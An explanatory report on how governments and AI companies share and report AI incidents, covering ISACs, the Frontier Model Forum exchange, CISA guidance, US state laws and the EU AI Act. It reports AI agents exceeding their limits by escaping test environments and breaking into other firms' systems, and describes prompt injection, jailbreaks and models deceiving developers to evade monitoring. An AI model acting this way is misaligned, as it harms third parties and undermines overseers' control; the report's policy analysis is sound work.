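# Sharing information about AI incidents and risks between government and industry

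## What is shared, who holds it, and how a report leads to a response

Companies, researchers and governments use AI incident reporting and information sharing to tell one another what has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, with AI systems. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or breaches a safeguard. Examples include a chatbot feeding a user's delusions, a criminal using a model to write malicious software, and an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) leaving its test environment and entering somebody else's network.

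Governments want to hear about AI incidents so that they can respond to harm sooner and decide which national security threats to deal with first, and companies want to hear about them so that they can fix a weakness before it affects their own customers. But no single party sees a whole incident. The developer that trained the model, the business that deployed it, the person using it, whoever was harmed and one or more government agencies each hold only some of the facts, and often can't learn much from those facts alone.

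### Who sees what

The developer usually holds the most information. Its logs can contain the instructions the model received, the web pages and files it read, its written-out reasoning and every action it took (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). Change logs can show whether a recent update introduced the problem. The developer also has the results of its own safety tests, and account data that might show that one person is using forty accounts to ask harmless-looking questions.

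This record is incomplete. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may see no inputs or outputs, because anyone can run a copy on their own machines.

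A deployer, such as a bank that builds a model into its customer service, knows what it asked the model to do, which databases and tools it connected, and what normal operation looks like. It rarely knows how the developer trained the model or what went wrong in testing. The user knows which accounts and permissions they handed over. Some of what the user knows never appears in a log. For example, the record of an agent's browser session may not show that the user agreed to a site's data collection policy the week before.

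The injured third party mostly sees the damage, such as an unexplained payment or an unknown user in its server logs. It may have no contract with the developer and may not know that an AI system was involved, let alone whose system it was.

A government agency typically starts with less technical information than anyone in industry. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes this information deficit as inherent and gives the example of early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. But an agency can have a broader view, because it hears from the police, allied governments and its own intelligence services. If companies also report to it, it may be the only party able to notice that three unrelated firms have described the same attack.

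Pooling all this might still not settle what happened. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. An agent's failure unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads, sometimes across several machines whose clocks don't match. If one agent hands part of its task to another, an investigator has to establish whose permissions each agent was using, and whether the fault began with the original instruction, the data, a tool or the handover. Pustozerova and colleagues also cautioned that there may be no single true account of an incident, only different "realities", because incidents happen where people and agents interact.

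### Kinds of information

Incident reports are the most familiar kind, and thousands are already public. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm when Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024. But that database and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, take their cases from news articles. According to Ezell and colleagues, both sources lack the activity logs and system details needed to identify a cause.

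A near miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, such as when a monitoring program halts an AI agent just before it makes a payment nobody asked for. The OECD's term for roughly the same thing is "hazard", which it defines as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. It reserves "incident" for events that cause harm, for example to health, property, legal rights or critical infrastructure. A near miss can expose a weak safeguard before anyone is harmed. But because there is no victim to complain, outsiders will probably never learn of it unless the company tells them.

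A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, let an attacker hide instructions in an email that made the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices described the flaw but, as Ezell and colleagues observed, left out the details that would show why the assistant followed the instructions. Another company would need those details to check its own product for the same flaw.

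Threat information describes malicious groups and the accounts, techniques and internet addresses they use. Banning a group solves the problem only for the developer that bans it, because the group can move to a competitor's model the same day.

The last kind is information about a dual-use capability, an ability of a model that serves legitimate work but could also cause serious harm, such as skill at finding software flaws or designing biological experiments. A developer may discover one in a routine test. This information doesn't fit easily into an incident report because nothing has happened yet, but it gives a government the most time to respond. Kolt and colleagues suggested that national security experts who learn of a new cyber or biological capability could propose further tests or controls before anyone misuses it.

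Kolt and colleagues also proposed different recipients for different kinds of information. Details of training methods and upcoming training runs would go only to government. Information about incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information of their own. They conceded that the boundary is hard to draw, because a description of how a developer makes its model refuse dangerous requests is both safety information and a trade secret.

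### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in May 2026 were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its paper from that month, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argued that people use the three terms in the title interchangeably, and that systems designed without distinguishing them will suit none of the three jobs.

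| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | The continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge | A formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred | The work of containing an event, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
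| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Any direction, among companies, researchers and government | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |

One discovery can lead to sharing, reporting and response. A developer that finds a new way around its safeguards is sharing when it tells its rivals and a government agency about it. The developer is reporting if someone has already used the method to do damage and it files a notice required by law. Meanwhile, its engineers respond by blocking the method and closing the accounts involved.

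Much of the brief is about how the three can interfere with one another. Sharing depends on trust, and a company will say less in a friendly briefing if it expects the briefing to trigger a legal duty to report. If the definition of "incident" is too broad, there will be so many reports that serious ones are missed. If companies must report the root cause before they have had time to find it, their early reports will be wrong. An authority may also be able to receive reports but have nobody able to act on them.

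These warnings are sensible, but they come from the companies that would have to report, and all but the last favor narrower duties or longer deadlines. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's brief holds that near misses and other early signals generally fit better in voluntary channels. The distinction doesn't require this. A law could name certain near misses as qualifying events, and a notice about one would then be an incident report. Where to set the threshold is a separate question that the table doesn't settle.

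The Frontier Model Forum's own channel is narrow. In March 2025 its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities of concern such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. "Threats" here means attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, so the term doesn't cover everything a malicious customer might do with a model that works as designed. The brief credits the first year of exchange with concrete safety improvements at member companies but describes none of them. As of May 2026, only members took part in the exchange, and the Forum was still exploring what it might share with governments. Two days after the brief appeared, the Forum said at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

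### When the AI system is the source

Since September 2026 US agencies have been under orders from President Trump to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) where they used to write "artificial intelligence", a change that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI, as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported, and it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

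The new name appears in the title of the main federal guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. NIST published it in October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices for companies and defines a control incident as one in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the limits or human oversight that the operator set. A control incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if no outsider is harmed.

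US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates security policy or law. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. But a control incident may involve no hacking, as when an agent makes unauthorised financial transactions, contacts strangers or moves machinery without permission.

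NIST, NSA and CISA call an agent's action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The distinction matters because a hijacked agent needs better defences against outsiders. If an agent exceeded its task unprompted, the fault may lie in its training, and every other copy of the same model may share it.

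*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), an earlier federal outline presented at the May workshop, uses different categories. It separates attacks on AI systems from incidents in which the use or failure of an AI system causes harm. The second group includes both malfunction and deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help make a bioweapon. Such misuse is not a control incident, because the model did what its user wanted.

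All these definitions sort events by cause, which is what the first person to notice an incident is least likely to know. A company that finds an AI agent intruding in its network cannot tell from its own records whether a criminal directed the agent, a hidden instruction hijacked it, or it acted without being told to. The evidence that would settle this is in the developer's logs. If people have to choose a category when they first report an incident, many will choose the wrong one, so it seems wiser to let the category change as evidence comes in.

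### From the event to the lesson

The developer's monitoring software, a puzzled customer, an independent researcher or the victim may discover an incident. Whoever discovers it then tells those who need to know, including the affected parties, the government and sometimes the public. Victims can find it hard to notify the developer, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to open a channel through which affected outsiders can reach them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. It is also not settled which of the companies involved should notify others. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future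 work.

The recipient then has to triage the report by judging how urgent it is and who should handle it. Next, engineers contain the problem by stopping the agent, changing stolen passwords, blocking the technique or withdrawing a version of the model. Last, if it happens at all, somebody writes down what went wrong in a form that other companies can use.

Three intervals make up the time between the event and its containment. Detection lag runs from the event to its discovery, notification lag from discovery until those who need to know have heard, and response lag from then until containment:

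total delay = detection lag + notification lag + response lag

Triage time counts as notification lag until the report reaches a team that can act on it, and as response lag after that. If a report sits in the wrong agency's inbox for four days, for example, those days are notification lag.

Sharing can help firms respond to an incident sooner, as an invented example shows. During a test, a developer's agent gets onto the internet and copies files from firm A. The developer finds this in its logs 20 days later. It then takes another 15 days for its lawyers to discuss what to say and its staff to find someone at firm A to call. Firm A needs 5 more days to change its passwords and rebuild a server. If the developer belonged to a sharing body with agreed contacts and legal terms, the call would take one day, and the body would warn its other members at the same time. Firm B, a member that the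 agent entered on day 18 through the same weakness, would read the warning on day 21, search its records and find the intrusion that day.

| Invented example, in days | Detection lag | Notification lag | Response lag | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, no sharing body | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Firm A, with a sharing body | 20 | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| Firm B, with a sharing body | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

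Sharing cut firm A's notification lag by two weeks. It did not shorten firm A's detection lag, because nobody had anything to share until day 20. Firm B gained most, because another company's discovery gave it an early warning. The response lag stayed at five days throughout. A warning that includes a tested fix could shorten it a little, but most of that time is spent on work that the firms' own staff must do. CISA has treated slow response as a problem in its own right, and in December 2026 it pressed defenders to contain intrusions by AI agents faster (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

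A developer that discovers its agent misbehaving can switch it off the same day, long before it finds anyone to contact, and this may stop some of the harm. But the victim's passwords remain stolen, so delay in reporting the incident still matters.

Slow detection also leads to lost evidence. If the developer in the example had taken 35 days to notice the break-in, it would already have deleted its record of it under a 30-day retention period. EU law requires operators of certain AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues doubted that this is always enough, because an attacker who gradually plants material in an agent's memory may go unnoticed for longer.

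### Four positions on how sharing should work

Nearly everyone who writes about these delays wants information to move faster, but they disagree about who should have to send it, to whom, and with what protection. Supporters of voluntary sharing would let companies decide what to disclose and shield them from legal penalties for disclosing it, arguing that companies afraid of penalties disclose little. Supporters of mandatory reporting would set in law which events companies must report and how soon, arguing that a company has the most reason to hide its worst failures. Those who put security agencies first would send warnings of dangerous capabilities and serious attacks to the parts of government that can act on them in secret, before wider disclosure helps an attacker. Advocates of public reports and independent investigation would publish what happened and have someone other than the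 developer establish the cause, so that victims, researchers and voters can judge both the developer and the government.

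## The case for voluntary sharing with legal protection

People who favour voluntary sharing point out that a company knows little in the first hours of an incident. A developer may have an odd pattern in its logs and a guess about the cause, but no idea whether anyone was harmed. Another developer could use that guess immediately to search its own logs for the same pattern, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use it against the company. If a company expects a court or a regulator to read its warning, its lawyers will delay it until the facts are firm, then cut it to what they can defend. The Frontier Model Forum argued in its May 2026 brief that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a gain for their competitors. On this view, a company will share an early, frank warning that may be wrong only if it trusts the recipients not to use it as evidence.

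It also matters who receives the warning, because a regulator that hears about a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) cannot repair anyone's model, while safety engineers at a rival company can repair theirs, perhaps the same day. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that building on relationships people already trust would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

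Companies have a reason beyond goodwill to share information, since those that do receive their rivals' warnings in return. The law can also make sharing less risky by barring some uses of the information against the company that disclosed it. Supporters expect companies to share whenever the value of what they stand to learn exceeds the harm disclosure could do them.

### How an ISAC works

In the United States, voluntary sharing usually happens through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes ISACs as central hubs for the owners and operators of infrastructure such as water, finance and healthcare. If a bank finds a fake login page, for example, it can send the page's address and a sample of the malicious code to its ISAC. Analysts there compare them with what other members and the government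 have sent, judge how serious the threat is, and warn all members, with instructions for detecting and blocking it. They can leave out the bank's name.

An ISAC also gives its members a place to talk. The information technology industry's center, the IT-ISAC, runs a technical committee and special interest groups, some of which focus on AI threats. ISACs share warnings with each other through a national council and have established procedures for receiving sensitive intelligence from the government.

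Most ISACs are private bodies, but the one for telecommunications sits inside CISA. In May 2026 AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and five other telecoms companies set up a private one, according to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026). After Chinese hackers got into US telephone networks in the Salt Typhoon intrusions, the companies concluded that they needed to deal with one another directly, TeleInfoToday (2026) reported. They wanted their own channel even though they already had a government-run one, which fits the argument for sharing among peers. But the reason they gave was the pace of attacks, not fear of what officials might do with their reports.

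### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing channel is the closest thing frontier developers have to an ISAC. In mid-2026, neither the developer of the Grok models nor any Chinese developer belonged to it. The March 2025 agreement behind the channel covers three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

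| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks; data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt material in training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Suspected attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; hacking; a model's capacity to act on its own |

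The Forum limited the exchange to major risks to national security and public safety, so it does not cover a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions. A control incident has no category of its own and would qualify only if it exposed a flaw or a worrying capability. Members may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, such as testing models, detecting attacks and preparing incident response plans. These limits are meant to keep the exchange useful and prevent members from using it to study a competitor's product.

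Most of what outsiders know about how the channel is used comes from the Frontier Model Forum. While lawyers and experts were still working out the terms, the Forum tried out briefings on work its members had already published, including several jailbreaks Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use prompts", which are requests about hacking or biology that both honest researchers and criminals might make. The Forum has not said how many warnings members have exchanged.

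The best-documented use of the Forum is instead to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of another company's model, against that company's terms. In April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum this way. Meserole argued in his testimony that distillation of this kind is a safety problem because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute on national security, describes it as a commercial problem too, because many of the Chinese models in question are cheaper or free. The case shows that fierce competitors can share information when doing so serves both safety and profit, but it is weak evidence that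 one of them would tell the others about an embarrassing failure of its own.

### What a company sends to the government

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) explains how AI developers and businesses that use AI can share information with the government. Everything in it is voluntary. The information goes through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's programme for working with companies and foreign partners.

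The company begins by emailing the JCDC or filling in an encrypted web form. A checklist suggests what to include:

- what happened, how the company found out and how confident it is;
- technical traces of the attack, such as internet addresses, with times;
- the model's name, version and developer, any known details of its training data, and the outside systems it could reach;
- who was affected, how badly and roughly how many people;
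- what the attacker typed into the model and how the model responded;
- any suspicion about who was responsible, and what the company has done to fix the problem.

CISA accepts incomplete reports. It urges partners to share "early and often" because the causes of AI security problems are hard to find. Supporters of voluntary sharing give the same reason for why first warnings should not involve lawyers or deadlines.

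Labels from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use worldwide, set how far recipients may share information. RED limits it to the individual recipients. AMBER lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need to know, and AMBER+STRICT limits it to the organisation. GREEN lets them share it across their professional community but not publicly, and CLEAR sets no limit. The labels work because people who ignore them stop receiving information. They do not override public-records law, so a company that wants protection from disclosure under that law needs a statute.

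CISA then checks the report, combines it with others, removes identifying details and adds context from its own sources. It may share the result, within the limits of the label, with companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments and allied countries. It can also identify and notify victims, share tools for detecting the attack, publish a warning or coordinate action against the attacker's servers. CISA can take these steps at the same time and chooses among them as the facts change.

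Before it published the playbook, CISA ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. According to its page on the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, CISA designed them to find out what companies and agencies would need to tell one another about a cyber incident involving an AI system, how companies would respond to an attack that unfolds in several stages, and where the response plans of industry and government fell short. At the second exercise, CISA presented a draft of the playbook to AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. Such exercises are a sensible way to find gaps in a procedure, but they can't show whether companies would be as forthcoming about a real incident, because companies have nothing to lose by admitting an invented one.

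CISA's playbook excludes what the agency calls AI safety topics, such as risks to life, health, property or the environment, and tells companies to handle those through their own procedures. A hospital could use the playbook to report that someone had hacked its diagnostic model, but it would need another way to report that a bad update had caused the model to misdiagnose patients.

### What the 2015 Act protects

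The playbook relies on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that shares information in the way the Act prescribes is protected from lawsuits over the sharing itself. Competitors can exchange warnings without breaching antitrust law. The shared information is exempt from disclosure under federal, state and local freedom of information laws, and regulators may not use it in enforcement. The company also keeps its legal privilege and trade secret claims over the documents it shares.

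All of this applies only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that someone shares for a cybersecurity purpose. An indicator is information that helps identify a threat, such as a malicious address or a method of exploiting a flaw. A defensive measure detects or blocks a threat. In the playbook, CISA interprets the Act as covering information about AI only if it fits one of those definitions.

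That probably covers a report about a flaw such as EchoLeak. It leaves out the chatbot and the delusional user, and a test result showing that a model can help design a pathogen. If an AI agent broke into another company's network without instructions, the traces of the break-in would probably qualify, but the developer's account of how training produced the behaviour probably would not, even though other developers would learn most from that account.

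Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). FDD wants the Act to cover AI companies explicitly. It points out that US antitrust authorities had few concerns about cybersecurity cooperation in their 2014 guidance, except where companies share information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Warnings about distillation may contain a good deal of such information.

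Congress gave the Act an end date, and it expired at the end of September 2025. Since then, lawmakers have renewed it only for short periods, through stopgap spending bills, and have let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension became law on 2 September 2026 and moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026; EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). The protections therefore continued past 30 September and were still in force in early December.

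Bills in both chambers would extend the Act to 2035 and have support from both parties, but a dispute that has little to do with cybersecurity is holding up a longer renewal. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will not let a long extension through without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the law with the agency. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups asked Congress in November to extend the protections. Meanwhile, the White House's AI task force was discussing how to encourage infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

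If legal protection matters as much as supporters think, a year of lapses and reprieves should have reduced sharing. Daniel told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change". This is only weak evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because the protections applied for part of that year and established partners could rely on existing contracts and habits. Daniel suspected that the uncertainty had deterred organisations that might otherwise have started or expanded their sharing. Many AI developers and their business customers would be new to sharing.

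### The plan for an AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC devoted to AI, so that companies and agencies could share information about AI security threats across every infrastructure sector. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC built around a technology instead of an industry.

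The IT-ISAC argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a separate ISAC for AI is unnecessary. AI is one of many tools attackers use, and nobody has proposed separate ISACs for phishing or custom-made malware. Existing ISACs look at all the threats to their members together and know how each industry works. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI threats.

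The administration replies that AI security problems cross every sector. A flaw in one widely used model could affect banks, hospitals and power companies in the same week, and a central body could warn all of them at once. The IT-ISAC could answer that ISACs already pass warnings to one another. The IT-ISAC's argument is persuasive when criminals use AI as a tool, but weaker when the AI system itself causes the trouble, because an ISAC that tracks hackers has no particular reason to collect evidence about models that exceed their instructions. An AI-ISAC limited to "AI-security threat information", the Action Plan's phrase, might not collect it either.

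By February 2026 the plan was at the draft memo stage. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said agencies were still considering several options and had no timeline. He wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and to get the design right so that industry would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". The Forum's members had already been running something close to such a group for almost a year. In April FDD was still urging the administration to speed up. In June Meserole, who runs one of the existing channels, told Congress that it should strengthen those channels rather than create entirely new ones. The plan does not appear to have launched since then.

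The government has also had to rebuild its broader arrangements for talking to infrastructure operators. For nearly two decades it met them through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was exempt from the open-meeting rules that normally apply to federal advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled CIPAC in March 2025, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that more than a year passed without a formal replacement, until the department unveiled ANCHOR-CI in mid-2026. Under ANCHOR-CI, sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils advise the department through CISA. AFCEA reported that it is exempt from the same rules because its members will discuss sensitive information. It will run for two years unless the department extends it.

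ANCHOR-CI restores a private forum for these conversations, but AI developers have no obvious place in it because the government does not treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August proposal to make it one and put CISA in charge. The White House has been moving the other way. It left CISA out of its new AI task force, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. Companies are unlikely to share information in confidence if they can't tell which agency they will be dealing with next year.

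### Deployers, users and the public

A channel that works well for its members may still do nothing for the people an incident hurts. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face, unlike OpenAI, does not belong to the Forum. Similarly, a bank that builds its customer service on a member's model will hear about a new jailbreak only if the developer decides to pass the warning on. The Forum plans to admit non-members to its exchange, but to start with other frontier AI companies.

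Supporters can reasonably answer that no single channel has to reach everyone. Developers could warn one another first, then send a version without the dangerous details to the ISACs, which already reach banks and hospitals. CISA could find and notify victims who don't belong to any group. This would work if the sender's label allowed each body to pass the warning on and each did so promptly. At present, nobody has a duty to make sure that happens.

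Users and the wider public are harder to accommodate. The Forum considers some material too dangerous to publish, which is plainly true of a working jailbreak for biological weapons. People can benefit from a repaired safeguard without seeing the report that led to it. But someone whose data an AI agent has copied needs to know that it happened and whose agent it was, and neither fact would help an attacker much. The exemption from public-records law that encourages the company to share information with the government also prevents the victim from finding out what the company shared, and admitting more companies to the exchange would not change that.

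The 2015 Act can also encourage only so much candour, because it protects a company from lawsuits over sharing a warning but not from lawsuits over the failure the warning describes. A developer whose carelessness caused serious harm can still expect to pay damages once the victims find out, and a voluntary system lets it stay silent.

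## The case for mandatory reporting

The company that knows most about a failure often has the most to lose by describing it. Supporters of mandatory reporting doubt that goodwill or legal protection will be enough to make companies report, and several cases from 2026 fit their argument. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

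These cases are evidence that companies delay sharing information, but they don't show how much companies conceal, because nobody can count the cases that never came to light. OpenAI's explanation for the Australian delay was also fairly innocent. It had wanted to finish its internal investigation, and it later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. But a legal deadline applies to companies that are slow as well as to those that are hiding something.

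A regulator also needs reports from everyone to notice patterns. Suppose that agents at three developers each escape through the same flaw in a popular testing tool. If each developer independently has a one-in-three chance of volunteering a report, the chance that the regulator hears of at least two escapes is 7 in 27, or about 26%. If reporting is mandatory and all three comply, it hears of every escape. Press coverage is a poor substitute for mandatory reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) cites an almost 50% rise in AI incidents between April and October 2025 in an OECD database, but the database is based on news coverage, so some of the rise may reflect journalists' growing interest.

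Mandatory reporting may also benefit careful companies. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, even the most responsible company gets blamed for harm done by the least responsible one. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) makes a national security argument. It classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, and proposes a legally mandated regime for incidents that happen after a model is deployed. Such a regime could have missed several of the most serious incidents of 2026, because they began in tests.

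### Three state laws with one definition

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly identical reporting laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public, and concluded that government needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The reporting duty applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The law does not cover models trained with less computing power, regardless of their capabilities.

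A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

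A catastrophic risk, for these purposes, is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same definitions and thresholds.

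California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief. That wording is valuable because a company can't extend its deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

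The report can be short. California and New York require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. Neither state requires data on how heavily people were using the model, so officials will be able to count incidents but not calculate a rate, such as the accidents per mile that McGregor credits with building trust in aviation.

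Mandatory reporting still relies on companies to report themselves, so the state laws add other checks. California, New York and Illinois all let members of the public file reports. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks if they reveal a violation, but New York's law does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as a first in American law.

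The penalties are small. Only a "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a fine for failing to report. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). Illinois set the same limits. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue. A company that feared a costly lawsuit might risk the fine.

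Earlier versions of the California and New York bills were tougher. Late amendments to California's bill limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The bill that New York's legislature first passed covered critical failures of a developer's controls and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The version that takes effect in January has California's four categories instead.

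### Two duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties that share a definition of "serious incident". Article 55 applies to developers (the Act calls them "providers") of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must report serious incidents and possible fixes "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

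A serious incident, in the definition that DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes from Article 3(49), is an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

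A voluntary code of practice gives Article 55 more precise deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

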